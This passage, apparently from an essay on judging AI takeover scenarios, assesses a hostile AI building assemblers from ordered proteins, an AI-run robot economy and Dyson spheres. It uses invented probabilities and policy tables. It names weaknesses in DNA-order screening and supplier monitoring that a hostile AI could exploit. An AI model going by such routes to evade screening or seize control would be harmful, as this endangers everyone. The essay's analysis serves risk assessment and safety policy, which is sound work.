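If that order is right, safeguards against the earlier dangers will also affect the later one. For example, companies that make custom DNA can screen their orders, a measure The Straits Times supports against mirror life. An AI that planned to start with mail-order proteins would face much the same checks. Screening would not stop every plan, since a screener looks for known dangers and might not recognise a harmless-looking part of an unknown machine.

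Nielsen argues that an account of how an AI could destroy humanity convinces experts only if it is specific enough for them to check, and an account that specific could help somebody carry it out. Responsible writers therefore leave out their strongest examples, so the weakness of a published scenario is only modest evidence that unpublished ones are weak. Assemblers are a comparatively safe subject because no reader can build one, which may be part of the reason they appear in so many scenarios.

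Someone with no good arguments for a scenario could still claim that the best arguments are secret. Independent experts can examine dangerous material under confidentiality and publish a judgment without the details. Until they have done that for a particular scenario, an assessor should not raise its probability because of evidence that only a small group has seen.

### Judging three cases

The table applies these standards to an assembler that a hostile AI builds within weeks from proteins it has ordered, an economy run by AIs and robots that no longer needs people, and a Dyson sphere. A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light.

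| Use | Assembler within weeks | AI-run robot economy | Dyson sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring possibilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing research | Yes, for a few cheap questions | Yes, as a priority | Only in astronomy |
| Setting safety thresholds | Only through abilities that also matter elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Persuading the public | Only as an example, with its doubts stated | Yes, without firm dates | No |
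| Making law | No | Yes, for reporting and monitoring | No |

**The assembler.** The middle column of the earlier invented table gave a hostile superintelligence a 3.6% chance of winning with assemblers within two years. To shorten this to about a month, the assessor has to change two of the four numbers. With three days per delivery, a month allows only nine rounds of experiments, so the chance of developing the machine might drop from 0.3 to 0.01. People would have less time to notice, so the chance of finishing undetected might rise from 0.3 to 0.6. The result is

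0.8 × 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0024

or about 1 in 400 (both changes are invented). This is much too large to dismiss as a case of Pascal's mugging. If a hostile superintelligence had a one-in-ten chance of existing, the expected loss would be nearly two million of the eight billion people now alive.

The scenario is unsuitable as a basis for law because a legislator could not justify the 0.01 probability in a way that opponents could check, not because the probability is low. It might as easily be 0.0001 or 0.1. A law aimed only at assemblers would also save far fewer than two million expected lives, because an AI that could not use them might win another way. Laws against hidden copying of AI models or unscreened orders would do more, and their supporters can defend them without mentioning assemblers.

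Research is different because some of it is cheap. Chemists could test whether tools like CBN's still work at room temperature, and security researchers could check whether suppliers notice when software places an unusual series of orders. The estimate for dry machines would fall if the tools failed, and if suppliers missed the orders, that would expose a weakness criminals could also use.

Anyone who presents the scenario in public should say what it is for. If a speaker says "Here is one way it might happen, and many chemists doubt it", their case still stands if the chemists are right.

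The robot economy scenario is less dramatic but has better evidence behind it. Factories, robots and power stations already exist, and analysts can measure how many people it takes to run them. A government could base a threshold on that number, for example by requiring a safety review when AI systems run an advanced chip plant with fewer than ten people on site (an invented limit). It could also make companies report how much of their supply chain runs without human approval. These rules would cost little and produce useful information even if no AI ever turned hostile.

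A stricter law, such as a ban on fully automated chip plants, would need more evidence than anyone has. It would raise the price of goods in exchange for protection against an AI whose goals nobody knows, and if only one country passed it, the main effect would be to move the plants elsewhere. A lawmaker who may want such a law later could still pass the reporting rules first, since without them nobody would know when it was needed.

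Dates are the weakest part of a public warning. Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double about once a year assumes the economy is already automated, so it can't be used to predict when that will happen. If a speaker predicts the year of the takeover and is wrong, the rest of the warning will be harder to believe, as happened with Yudkowsky's forecast for 2010.

No law of physics forbids a Dyson sphere, and the idea has a legitimate scientific use. A sphere would give off waste heat as infrared light, so astronomers can look for any that other civilisations might have built. In 2024 a team searched data on about five million stars and found seven candidates, though others soon argued that distant galaxies behind the stars explained at least some of them.

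A Dyson sphere is useless as a threshold for planning against AI because it would come too late. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶. If energy use doubled every year, it would take 44 years to reach the Sun's whole output. After 13 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. By then people would long since have kept or lost control of the machines, and the threshold would still be three decades away.
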